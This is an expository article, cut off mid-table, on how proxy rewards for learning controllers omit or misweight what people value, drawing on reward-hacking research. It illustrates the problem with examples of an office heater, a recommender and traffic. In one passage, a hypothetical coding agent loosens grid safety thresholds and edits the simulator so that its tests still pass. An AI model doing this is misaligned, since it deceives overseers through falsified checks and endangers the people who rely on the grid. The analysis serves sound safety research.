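# Learning objectives for adaptive AI controllers, and what narrow targets leave uncovered

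## What a learning controller optimises

A controller is a rule that determines what a machine does next, given what the machine can observe. The rule can be as simple as a thermostat's, which fires a boiler below 19 °C, or as complicated as the one a ride-hailing platform uses to pick a driver for each request. For a long time engineers wrote such rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, they instead write a score, and a training procedure searches for a rule that scores well. Anything the engineers care about can then affect the machine's behaviour only through the score or through limits they impose separately. The score seldom covers everything people want from the machine.

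### Reward, return and expected return

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard loop. At each time step, the controller receives a state, which is the information it has about the current situation, such as the temperature of a room and the hour of the day. It then selects an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the controller, moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number for that step. Nobody tells the controller which action would have been correct, whereas in supervised learning the training examples include the answers. Researchers call the controller's rule for choosing actions a policy, written π, so "controller" and "policy" refer to the same thing. Usually π gives a probability for each possible action in each state, which lets the controller try different actions.

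A run's return is the sum of its rewards, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. For tasks with no natural end, researchers multiply later rewards by increasing powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The action with the highest immediate reward may not bring the highest return. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage to a crowd while its battery runs low. The drone earns a high reward for each minute it stays above the crowd and a low one for flying off to recharge, but recharging may bring the higher return because a drone with a flat battery earns nothing.

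The same controller will do better on some days than on others, so training aims at the average, the expected return J(π) = E[G], which is what "the objective" usually means. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe J as a ranking of policies: if J(π_A) is greater than J(π_B), π_A counts as the better controller, even if an observer would disagree. Even a perfect optimiser, they add, "is only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing". Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over many runs estimates it. Many learning algorithms roughly alternate between estimating J for the current policy and using the estimate to choose a new one.

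Other fields use other names. In control theory and motion planning, the controller minimises cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Researchers in evolutionary algorithms use the term fitness, which they often compute as a plain average over a handful of runs. In utility theory, G is the utility of an outcome and J is the expected utility. These differences matter little for what follows. An engineer who has tuned a cost function has faced the same problem, even without ever training a neural network.

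Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J in another form. Let F(s, a) be the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s during a run, with later times discounted. Then J is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Behaviour affects J only through the rewards attached to it, so two controllers that collect the same rewards get the same J, even if people would find them very different to live with.

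### A heating controller with no term for air

Take an invented case. A controller runs the heating of an office in winter and can also open or close the supply of fresh air. Its designer charges it, every hour, for the energy it uses plus twice the temperature error, the number of degrees by which the room misses its target. Outside air is cold and needs heating, so ventilation costs energy. The two options come out as follows:

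- Fresh air on: energy 10, temperature error 1, score −(10 + 2 × 1) = −12
- Fresh air off: energy 6, temperature error 1, score −(6 + 2 × 1) = −8

Over a ten-hour day the return is −120 with ventilation and −80 without, so training will lead the controller to shut off the fresh air and keep it off. By mid-afternoon the people in the office have headaches. The sensors and code are working correctly, but the return doesn't include air quality, so the controller shuts off ventilation to gain 4 units an hour. It would do the same for a gain of 0.1.

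*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the general point that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that a system optimising it may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain at its task. In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody may be able to list everything that needs a penalty in advance. The paper also gives a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average, which is that the existing state of the world may already reflect what people prefer, so a disturbance tends to lead away from it. The office, for example, has ventilation because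 somebody decided that its occupants needed air.

Indifference is weaker than hostility. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) illustrate this in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* with people who harm animals by cutting down a rainforest in pursuit of something else. The result is a catastrophe for the animals, but arguably much better than deliberate torture would be. A controller built to make the air as bad as possible would behave quite differently from the one in the office, which lets the air go stale only because doing so produces a saving. With the same score, the office controller would open the supply on a mild day, when outside air could bring the room to its target without heating or cooling. Leaving a quantity out of the score does damage when that quantity competes with something the score includes. Such competition is common wherever resources are limited, and Zhuang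 and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions it can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

### What adaptation adds

All of this applies to a controller that learns once and then stays fixed, whereas an adaptive controller keeps learning. *Recital 12* of the EU AI Act describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that allows a system to change while in use. The corresponding idea among researchers is continual reinforcement learning, which *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

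For most deployed systems, engineers have instead trained a policy, frozen it, and retrained it when its performance slipped. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix". The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol was frozen in this way. Behdin and colleagues argue that the practice is a mistake wherever a reward signal remains available after deployment and the world is too complicated for any training phase to cover fully. Seasons change, hardware ages, and the controller's own actions alter the conditions it faces next.

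Two commercial systems that keep learning are Cursor Tab and Lyft's matching algorithm. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. After each release, collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This method cut the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. Lyft's algorithm, which updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches, brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue and shortened pickup times. These are good results on the quantities the companies measured, but an acceptance rate does not measure whether the accepted code was correct.

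In such systems, the controller's behaviour changes while the objective stays the same until someone rewrites it. Suppose the office controller learned in a simulator where the fresh air supply was always on. A frozen copy would ventilate the building for as long as it ran. An adaptive copy varies its actions a little, and one afternoon in its third week it closes the supply and receives a score of −8 instead of −12. From then on, it closes the supply more often. The gap in the score was there from the first day, but an inspector watching the controller then would have seen nothing wrong. Lyft ran extensive trials before its global rollout, which is a sensible precaution, but a trial only examines behaviour while it is running, and a controller that keeps learning can behave differently afterwards.

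Freezing a controller does not guarantee safety. If the simulator had included the option of closing the supply, the frozen controller would have learned the fault in simulation and kept it. The gap comes from the score, while adaptation affects when it appears and how thoroughly the controller exploits it.

Goals also change, which Behdin and colleagues list among their reasons for continual learning. Regulators issue new rules, and the people who run a system revise their priorities, so a reward that was complete when its designer wrote it can become incomplete. An adaptive controller has an advantage here if somebody updates the reward, because it will follow the new one without waiting for a full retraining. Otherwise, it keeps improving at a task that people no longer want done in that way.

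### True objective, proxy and reward hacking

The true objective is what the designer or the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy is the written objective that stands in for it. An attribute is one aspect of the outcome that people care about, such as energy use, comfort or clean air. An omitted attribute is part of the true objective but does not affect the proxy. The AI Act notes a similar gap, in that a system's objectives may differ from the purpose its provider intends.

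Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that engineering and cognitive limits make it intractable to list every attribute that belongs in the true objective. They read the story of King Midas, who wished that all he touched would turn to gold and then starved, as the story of an incomplete wish. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could in principle specify their own preferences given enough time, and are uncertain only because they have had almost none. That assumption is generous, and it concerns a single designer, whereas people often disagree about what the objective should be. Knox and colleagues note that a self-driving car has passengers, a manufacturer, regulators, and pedestrians near it, whose interests differ. They had found no research on how to measure how well a utility function conforms to the interests of such a group.

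For the office, at least, one can simply stipulate it. Suppose that an hour of stale air is as bad for the occupants as 10 units of energy. The true score with fresh air on is still −12, and with fresh air off it is −8 − 10 = −18. The proxy ranks "off" above "on" and the true objective ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues make this reversal their definition. A proxy and a true objective are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

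J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if some change in policy could raise the proxy score while worsening performance on the true objective, even if training never reaches the policy with the highest proxy score. They chose this definition because nobody can predict well which policies a training run will pass through.

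An omission does not always cause a reversal. If the occupants put an hour of stale air at 3 units, the true score with the supply off would be −11, and closing it would be the right decision by their own valuation. The break-even point is 4 units. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much to the owner.

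"Poor performance" also needs a standard of comparison, and authors differ on which to use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a controller as reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than the existing base policy it started from. In a traffic simulation where the proxy was average speed, autonomous cars learned to block a highway's on-ramps. The average rose because highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, but the true reward fell below what typical human driving achieves. Marklund and colleagues instead compare with the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the system. The choice of baseline can change the verdict. If the office's old heating system ventilated properly and had a true score of −12, the new controller, at −18, is reward hacking by the base-policy standard. If the old system kept the fresh air off and burned 8 units of energy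 at the same temperature error, its true score was −20, and the new controller is an improvement, although a much better controller was available.

Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking", and its synonym "specification gaming", because both suggest the system is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed function. The objection is fair, but the terms are too well established to replace. They describe an outcome and do not imply cunning in the controller.

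### Four gaps

A training target's coverage is how much of the problem it includes, and coverage can fail for attributes, trade-offs or situations. The target can omit an attribute, as the heating score omits air quality. It can also include an attribute but value it wrongly, as when the designer sets a penalty of 2 units for stale air and the occupants would set it at 10. A trade-off can be impossible to select, because the designer adds up the terms with fixed weights and some good compromises between energy and air quality do not score best under any weights. Training can also leave out a situation, so that a controller trained in half-empty offices handles a crowded lecture hall badly even though its score includes air quality.

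Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for solutions that satisfy the objective as written but defeat its intent, such as a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. They treat the broken vase separately, as a side effect. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers both. The two papers do not conflict over situations missing from training, because Amodei and colleagues class these as failures that can occur even under a correct objective. Keeping that class separate is useful in practice because the remedies conflict. The controller in the lecture hall needs further training in fuller rooms, but the same training would only make the controller with no term for air close the supply more reliably.

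## Quantities the objective leaves out

The office controller's score did not depend on air, so it closed the air supply to save 4 units an hour. The damage stopped there because closing the supply left nothing more to save. Other omitted attributes can decline much further, and a controller may find many small ways of trading them for a higher score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of that trade to find out when it must lead to a bad outcome. Later authors have challenged the model's assumptions, with some success, and separate theoretical work examines what a designer can leave out of a reward without risking a reversal.

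### Attributes that share a budget

The model represents the world as L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that people care about. The true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any one attribute while the rest stay the same is an improvement. A constraint function C measures the resources a state uses. It is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

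The designer writes a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J. The controller starts from the current state of the world and changes it incrementally, staying within the feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it optimises completely, so that in the long run the proxy reaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has none. They assume nothing about how the controller does this, so their results apply to any learning algorithm that optimises the proxy completely.

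The model has no time steps, policies or chance events. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accounts for chance by treating each sᵢ as the expected amount of an attribute. But people may also care whether attributes go wrong together, which separate averages cannot capture.

Theorem 1 states that if the controller settles in a state s*, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof supposes the opposite, that some omitted attribute k is still above its bound in s*, and derives a contradiction:

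1. Lower attribute k by a small amount that keeps it above its bound. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on k.
2. C is strictly increasing, so the change lowers C and frees part of the budget.
3. C is continuous, so some scored attribute j can now rise a little without taking C above 0.
4. The proxy is strictly increasing in j, so it goes up. The new state is feasible and scores higher than s*, which means the controller had not finished optimising.

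This argument does not use U, the human utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be suboptimal, since people might gain more from the scored attributes than they lose on the others. Neth notes that, because the proof does not use U, it also covers a proxy based on something people do not value for itself but that has tended to accompany what they do value. He illustrates the theorem with a university department that maximises its publication count. The shared budget is the researchers' time, and originality uses up that time without adding to the count, so the department ends up publishing many variations on one paper.

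### A recommender that scores two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and the true utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents with the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers use A + B as the proxy.

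The paper starts from a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high. For illustration, suppose the attributes (A, B, C, D) start at (2, 2, 6, 6) and each has a lower bound of 0. Suppose also that the controller raises A and B by equal amounts and lowers C and D by equal amounts, without waste.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Budget used | Proxy A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
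| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 100 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the controller uses unused budget, so revenue and engagement (A and B) improve without reducing diversity or well-being (C and D). Once the budget is full, each further gain in A and B comes out of C and D. Up to (5, 5, 5, 5) this trade still raises the true utility. C and D start out higher than A and B, and because the budget limits the sum of squares, taking a unit from a high attribute frees more budget than adding a unit to a low one uses. Beyond that point, A and B gain less than C and D lose, and users become worse off. At (7, 7, 1, 1) they are only as well off as they were at the start, and the last stretch of optimization adds 0.14 to the proxy while taking 1.86 from the true utility.

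A team watching only A + B would see steady improvement from the first row to the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case the true utility eventually fell below its starting value.

### When the loss has no limit

The recommender ends up about 12% worse than it began, which is disappointing but hardly a disaster. Theorem 2 concerns losses of any size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if every controller that optimises the proxy completely ends with true utility at or below u. The theorem makes two conditions equivalent:

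- For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is some threshold such that the problem is u-costly whenever k's lower bound lies below it.

A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Here this means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or brings U(s) below u. Both the feasibility constraint and the requirement U(s) ≥ u are needed, because the constraint alone would let attributes fall without limit and the requirement alone would let them rise without limit.

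The argument from compactness to unlimited loss reuses the exchange in Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states that give people utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly in that state frees resources to raise a scored one. If the lower bound leaves room for this change, the new state has a higher proxy score than every state with utility of at least u. A controller that fully optimises the proxy must therefore end with utility below u, for any value of u.

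Neth gives a two-attribute example in which the true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With a lower bound of 0 on y, the controller ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the true utility is 4.25. Lowering the bound to −10 reduces the true utility to −5.7, and lowering it to −1,000 reduces it to about −996. However low y goes, x can never exceed 4.32. With the bound at −1,000, the controller gives up 1,000 units of y to gain 0.07 of a unit of x, because its objective counts only x.

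The recommender that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present as a case of Theorem 2 doesn't quite fit it, because a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is non-negative. Well-being of −3 would use as much of the budget as well-being of 3, so pushing it below zero uses resources instead of freeing them. The controller would therefore stop at zero even if the lower bound were far below, and the true utility can't end below 14.1 under this proxy. The example shows the rise and fall in true utility well, but unlimited loss requires a constraint like Neth's.

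To say which problems are compact in practice, the paper defines the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the recommender this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and 0.083 for well-being, so shifting resources towards revenue is right. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no small shift helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1) revenue is down to 0.07 and well-being up to 0.5, so the budget would do seven times as much good where the controller is taking it from.

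Proposition 1 guarantees compactness under three conditions. Each attribute's sensitivity must never increase as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. U and C must each be a sum of separate functions, one per attribute. An extra unit of any attribute must always use at least some fixed minimum of the budget. The sensitivity condition covers two common patterns, in which people value each further unit less or each further unit takes more of the budget to produce, so compactness may look like a mild assumption. The conditions are not necessary, however. Neth's example is compact but breaks the third condition, because the budget used by an extra unit of y tends to zero as y falls.

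### How well the premises hold

Neth's main objection is that compactness is the wrong test, and his own example shows why. Suppose the controller starts at (2, 2), where the true utility is 4. Compactness holds, and the controller drives y to its lower bound of 0, but people end up slightly better off, with a utility of 4.25. They would have broken even if the bound had been about −0.26, and lost out if it had been any lower. Theorem 2 establishes that a low enough bound brings disaster, but not whether the bound in a given case is low enough.

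Compactness also excludes too much. It fails for any true utility that has a minimum, because if u is set below that minimum, the states worth at least u include everything the constraint allows, down to minus infinity. But a proxy can clearly do harm even when utility has a minimum. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, which preserves the ranking of states. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the controller still ends up in a corner, but compactness no longer holds.

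He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted attribute above its bound. Given Theorem 1, a controller that optimises the proxy completely will then miss the best outcome. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its bound today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than today. The controller will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. The office satisfies Actual Balance if it starts with fresh air and its occupants put an hour of stale air at 10 units, since −18 is worse than −12. If they put it at 3, the condition fails, and so does the argument that the controller will leave them worse off.

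Neth measures the two shortfalls separately. Ideal proxy loss compares the controller's final state with the best feasible one, and actual proxy loss compares it with the starting point. For the recommender, they are 5.9 and 1.9 respectively. Finding and maximising the true utility would therefore be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 5.9 in utility.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attributes end up at their bounds, and the assumption that such states are worse than today's is most of the conclusion. That is no reason to reject the condition, which Neth defends by arguing that the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. The condition also lets an engineer replace a question about topology by asking the people affected whether they would accept an omitted attribute at its worst in exchange for the best the controller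 could do on everything it scores.

The exchange in Theorem 1 works only if lowering the omitted attribute frees something the controller can use. In the model this holds however low the attribute already is, because C is strictly increasing everywhere. In the office, once the air supply is closed, the air can get worse (if more people come in, for example) without saving any more energy. An omission matters over the range in which lowering the omitted attribute allows a scored one to increase, and that range may be short. The controller must also have a use for what is freed. A proxy that can be satisfied in full, such as "keep the room within a degree of 21", is not strictly increasing, and a controller that has met it gains nothing by lowering the other attributes further.

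Some omitted attributes improve along with the proxy. A clean filter reduces a fan's energy use and also improves the air, so a controller that scores only energy will still improve the air by calling for new filters. A physical link like this protects the attribute as long as the controller cannot save the energy another way. A correlation in past data offers much less protection. Neth observes that such correlations can vanish under optimisation, and Theorem 1 offers an explanation. Publication counts may have tracked good research while nobody was maximising them, but a department trying to maximise its count has a reason to sacrifice quality if doing so raises the count.

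The theorems' least realistic assumption is that optimisation is complete. Real training runs stop early, get stuck, or run out of money, and the theorems don't specify how fast the omitted attributes fall. On the route in the table, the recommender could reach 99% of its maximum proxy score before its users were any worse off than at the start. A less efficient route could hurt them much sooner, since the model allows a controller to waste resources on the way.

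Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how the outcome depends on the controller's ability. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, with a proxy objective based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy omits the safety margin, which protects against a large blackout. An incompetent agent could do none of this because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

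Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent:

bits of information about the true reward ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D.

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of these chances. D grows with the gap between a safe level of performance and what an agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward. The factor 1/p arises because any one safe outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of fallbacks. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

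The bound relies on the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would then learn nothing about another. The paper also considers clusters of outcomes that share a single reward, and argues that 1/p stays just as large if the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable. Human preferences generalise far more freely than that, so the terabyte figure is best read as what would follow if preferences did not generalise so freely.

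A second result in the same paper, called Goldilocks' Law, applies to weaker optimisation. However little information a designer can convey, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than a policy chosen with no information, provided that the best such policies are not all equally good. The recommender behaves this way between proxy scores of 4 and 10. The law does not identify the right level of pressure, and an adaptive controller that keeps learning will tend to exceed that level unless someone restrains it.

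### Including every attribute is not enough

Neth pointed out that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be too simple, so adding attributes to the proxy, as Theorem 1 might suggest, is not always enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to that case. Its "tradeoff proxy" is strictly increasing in all the attributes that people care about, and differs from the true utility only in the rates at which it exchanges one attribute for another.

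The Pareto front is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, some tradeoff proxy will drive true utility down to a level η or lower if and only if the front (here including limits of feasible states) contains a point worth η or less to people. In their example, a restaurant's controller scores both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that increases in both will still be highest at the end of the front where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is as low as it can go.

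In the recommender, the least valuable points on the front put the whole budget into one attribute, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), which has a true utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1 ends at about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out diversity and well-being. Every proxy that omits well-being sends it to its bound if optimisation is complete, but a proxy that includes it may do nearly the same or very little harm, depending on its weights. Including every attribute also guarantees a final state on the front, which rules out the very worst states in most problems. For a tradeoff proxy to reach the worst state, the feasible set must contain a state that is neither at least as good as any other on every attribute nor at least as bad as any other on every attribute. Cross and colleagues consider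 such sets possible but not very natural.

### What a simpler reward can safely drop

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe the end state of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues ask whether a proxy is hackable, meaning that some improvement on it, at any stage, could reduce the true reward. Two rewards can be unhackable for the uninteresting reason that one is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or that the two are equivalent, ranking all policies identically.

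"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" first proves that, if the controller can choose among all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may pick actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does or if one of the two is trivial, rating all policies equally. A nontrivial proxy that drops a term is therefore hackable if the omission changes the ranking of policies at all, provided the true objective is also nontrivial. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on unlimited loss requires trade-offs that eventually become harmful.

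Randomness can make a safe proxy unsafe for the cleaning robot. If each room is worth 1, the proxy that ignores only the kitchen is safe as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It can fail when the robot chooses at random whether to clean a room. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on 90% of days, for a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second has the higher true return.

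The general proof relies on J being a sum of rewards R(s, a) multiplied by the visit counts F(s, a). Each policy is a point in a space whose axes are those counts, and each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some steps raise one return and lower the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, so from any interior point a controller can take a small step in any direction, including one that raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The same argument applies to any set of policies with volume in this space. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not avoid the problem, because both sets still have volume.

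The conclusion changes for finite sets of policies, which have no volume. As long as at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually rotate the reward's direction towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, and stop when a pair first ties. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies, since a finite environment has only finitely many. It suggests that a designer comparing ten finished controllers may be able to rank them safely with a simplified score, but it offers no such protection when a learner that adjusts its action probabilities continuously is trained on the same score.

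A simplification, in the paper's terms, can turn a strict preference between two policies into a tie, but it cannot reverse a preference or separate tied policies. If no two policies in a finite set have equal true returns, a non-trivial simplification always exists, but there may be few to choose from. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Rewards can produce 12 of those orders, and in each of the 12 only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied. A reward that ties three of the policies ties all four, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

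Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the cleaning robot. A designer can leave details out if, taken together, they matter less than any single detail that stays in. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each room at 1 safely ignores the differences between them, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is no longer safe, because it ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen even though they are worth only 2.5 together.

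In the office, the rule gives the same break-even point of 4 units as the earlier arithmetic. The words "taken together" matter because a single decision to close the supply could harm ten omitted attributes worth half a unit each. Their total of 5 units exceeds the break-even point, but a designer who considered them one at a time would have dismissed each as too small.

### Possible reversals and likely ones

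By the theorem on stochastic policies, almost every reward anyone has written is hackable. An unhackable proxy guarantees that no hacking will occur, but Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a reversal however small the loss and however unlikely the controller is to come across it. Because the definition is symmetric, it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but would do very well on the true reward. A dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue a solution to climate change, but this is no cause for alarm because the robot will not happen upon one. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting each by the chance that training reaches the policies involved, and leave both to future work.

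Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can match people's values in most states and still be catastrophic. In one of their models, a controller sets two switches at a railway junction where two trains are approaching. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. A proxy can match the first three values exactly but value the collision at 1, ranking it highest. If there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy always exists, however closely the designers require it to match the true utility, because it can copy that utility almost everywhere and add a very thin spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues say that this function is not particularly natural and that they have shown only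 that such proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. A distribution that favours simple functions is the obvious candidate, but the answer would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

The controller's starting policy also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses training by policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities in small steps towards higher reward, and describes a harmful error in which the proxy still ranks the best output first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model gives a bland and useless answer half the time and the best answer 1% of the time, and that its other answers are worthless. The proxy scores the bland answer 0.6, the best answer 1 and the others 0. The average score is 0.31, so the bland answer is above average and far more common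 than the best one. Training can stall near the bland answer, slowing the improvement in true reward, even though the policy with the highest proxy return is the one people want. The same scores would matter much less if the bland answer were rare at the start.

When diversity and well-being are left out of the objective but compete with revenue and engagement for the same budget, the recommender reaches a bad state through ordinary improvement, one small gain in revenue or engagement at a time. This requires neither a thin spike in the objective nor an unlucky start, because complete optimisation of revenue plus engagement (A + B) leads from any feasible state, by any route, to the same state, with nothing left for diversity or well-being.

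## Terms with the wrong weight, measure or range

Suppose the office's designer hears about the headaches and adds a penalty for each hour of stale air. With a penalty of 2 units, closing the supply scores −10 and opening it scores −12, so the controller still closes it. With a penalty of 5, closing scores −13 and the controller ventilates. Both penalties are too low, since the occupants rate the harm of an hour of stale air at 10 units, but only the lower one leads the controller to the wrong choice. The designer could also measure the air badly. If the penalty depends on how fast air moves past a sensor, the controller can avoid it by running a fan that recirculates the same stale air. If the only sensor is in the lobby, the controller can avoid the penalty by ventilating only the lobby.

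Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave these faults names and tested what each does to a trained controller. They illustrate them with traffic:

- **Misweighting** (wrong weight): the proxy and the true reward contain the same terms but differ on their relative importance. A city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration raises carbon emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too small a weight allows too much carbon.
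- **Ontological misspecification** (wrong measure): the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept. Congestion can mean a long average commute or a low average speed.
- **Scope misspecification** (wrong range): the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. A city that can afford to monitor speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

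The boundaries between these categories are loose. Pan and colleagues class a pandemic proxy with no term for political cost as ontological. But the proxy only omits an attribute, and one could equally say it gives that attribute a weight of zero.

Changing a wrong weight after training may not be enough to correct it, although it looks like the easiest fault to fix. Gans (2026) explains why for predictive systems in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Suppose a system estimates the probability that a meeting room will fill up. Opening the air supply needlessly has a weight of 4, and leaving it closed in a full room has a weight of 16. The supply should open when the probability is at least 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2. If the occupants later raise the 16 to 36, the threshold drops to 0.1 and the predictor can stay as it is. Designers often put the weights into the training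 loss instead, alongside a penalty on complexity that pulls estimates towards the middle. The predictor may then give nearly the same estimate for a room with a 5% chance of filling and one with a 15% chance, and no later threshold can separate them. Gans proves that training without the weights is at least as good under certain conditions, which some common choices of weights violate. He also assumes that whoever uses the estimate picks the right threshold, and building the weights in can be better where people find that hard.

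### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues paired nine proxies with true rewards in four simulated environments. In the traffic simulator, a controller sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic simulator, whose population is modelled on Austin, Texas, the controller raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In Riverraid, an Atari game, it flies a plane over a river. In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin every five minutes to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

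For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks whose parameter counts spanned two to four orders of magnitude, then scored the resulting controllers on the true reward.

| Simulator | Fault | Proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Weight | Penalises lane changes too little | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measure | Mean speed in place of commute time | Fell abruptly |
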